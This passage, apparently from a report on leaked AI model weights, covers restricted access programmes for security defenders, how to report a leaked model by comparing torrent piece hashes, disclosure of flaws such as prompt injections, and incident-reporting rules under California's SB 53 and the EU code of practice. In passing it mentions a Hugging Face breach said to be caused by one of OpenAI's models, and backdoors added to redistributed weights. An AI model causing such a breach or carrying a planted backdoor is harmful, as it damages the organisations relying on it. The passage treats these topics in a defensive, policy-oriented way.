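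Two other programmes give defenders a capable tool. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It offered the model to large technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had similar models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relaxes some of the refusals that hinder security work once it has checked a customer's identity.

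| Route | What it can provide | What outsiders still don't get |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Tests of new models, sometimes without safeguards | The institute's access, and any findings it keeps confidential |
| Independent evaluator | A second opinion on the developer's claims | The weights, in most cases, and control over what the developer reveals |
| Project Glasswing | A very strong model for finding software flaws | Any access unless Anthropic admits them; participants don't get the weights |
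| Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for approved defenders | The weights, and a way to keep their data from OpenAI |
| Open-weight model | Full white-box access and freedom to publish | The faults and newest abilities of the closed model |

These programmes can replace a leaked copy for most defensive work on other people's software, but they exclude many who need help. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. A hospital without a security team may never apply to a restricted programme, and an independent researcher may not qualify. Hugging Face wasn't in OpenAI's programme when hosted models refused to help its investigators. These exclusions are a good reason to widen lawful access, which open-weight models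 already partly provide. They do little to justify using stolen weights, because a hospital without a security team couldn't run them.

Researchers using the authorised routes would not see what somebody changed after the leak, such as a backdoor that a redistributor added. A defender who finds an altered file can help most by getting it, or a description of it, to the developer for comparison with the original. Outsiders also have no authorised route when they suspect a developer is hiding a serious fault and it refuses all access. They could go to a regulator, but in many countries it is unclear which regulator could force the developer to grant access.

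### Whom to tell

A defender can often report a leaked model without downloading it. The description file that comes with a torrent lists the files' names and sizes and the hashes of their pieces. She can send it to the developer's security team, along with where and when she found it. The developer can then split its own files into pieces of the same size, hash them and check whether the hashes match. This also guards against hoaxes, since criminals sometimes disguise malware as a leaked model. A mismatch doesn't prove the leak is fake, though, because a genuine copy that someone has converted to another format won't match either.

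A researcher who finds a link to leaked model weights should not post it publicly, even as a warning. If the developer doesn't respond to her report, or if criminals are already using the model, she can contact the police or the national cybersecurity agency. US trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. That protection covers telling the official about the copy, but it might not cover having downloaded it.

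A researcher who finds a weakness by studying a copy of a model should first tell whoever can act on it. That is usually the model's developer. If a prompt injection works on several models, she should tell all of their developers, and if the flaw is in a browser, she should tell the browser's maker. Dittrich and Kenneally recommend preparing a list of contacts before the research starts. They also warn that criminals may exploit a published flaw faster than others can fix it.

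Developers have reporting duties of their own, but a theft doesn't always trigger them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A government could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft under that clause.

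The EU's code of practice is stricter. Companies that signed it agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been harmed. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act even if they didn't sign. The Act defines these incidents by the harm they cause, so it is less clear that a theft alone would count.

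Both sets of reports go to officials, and neither reporting rule requires the developer to tell the public or outside defenders. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. Hospitals and software makers may therefore not hear of a theft in time to prepare. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same office. A defender who traces an injury to a stolen model could use that channel, but one who has only found the stolen weights would have to turn to the developer, the police or a cybersecurity agency.
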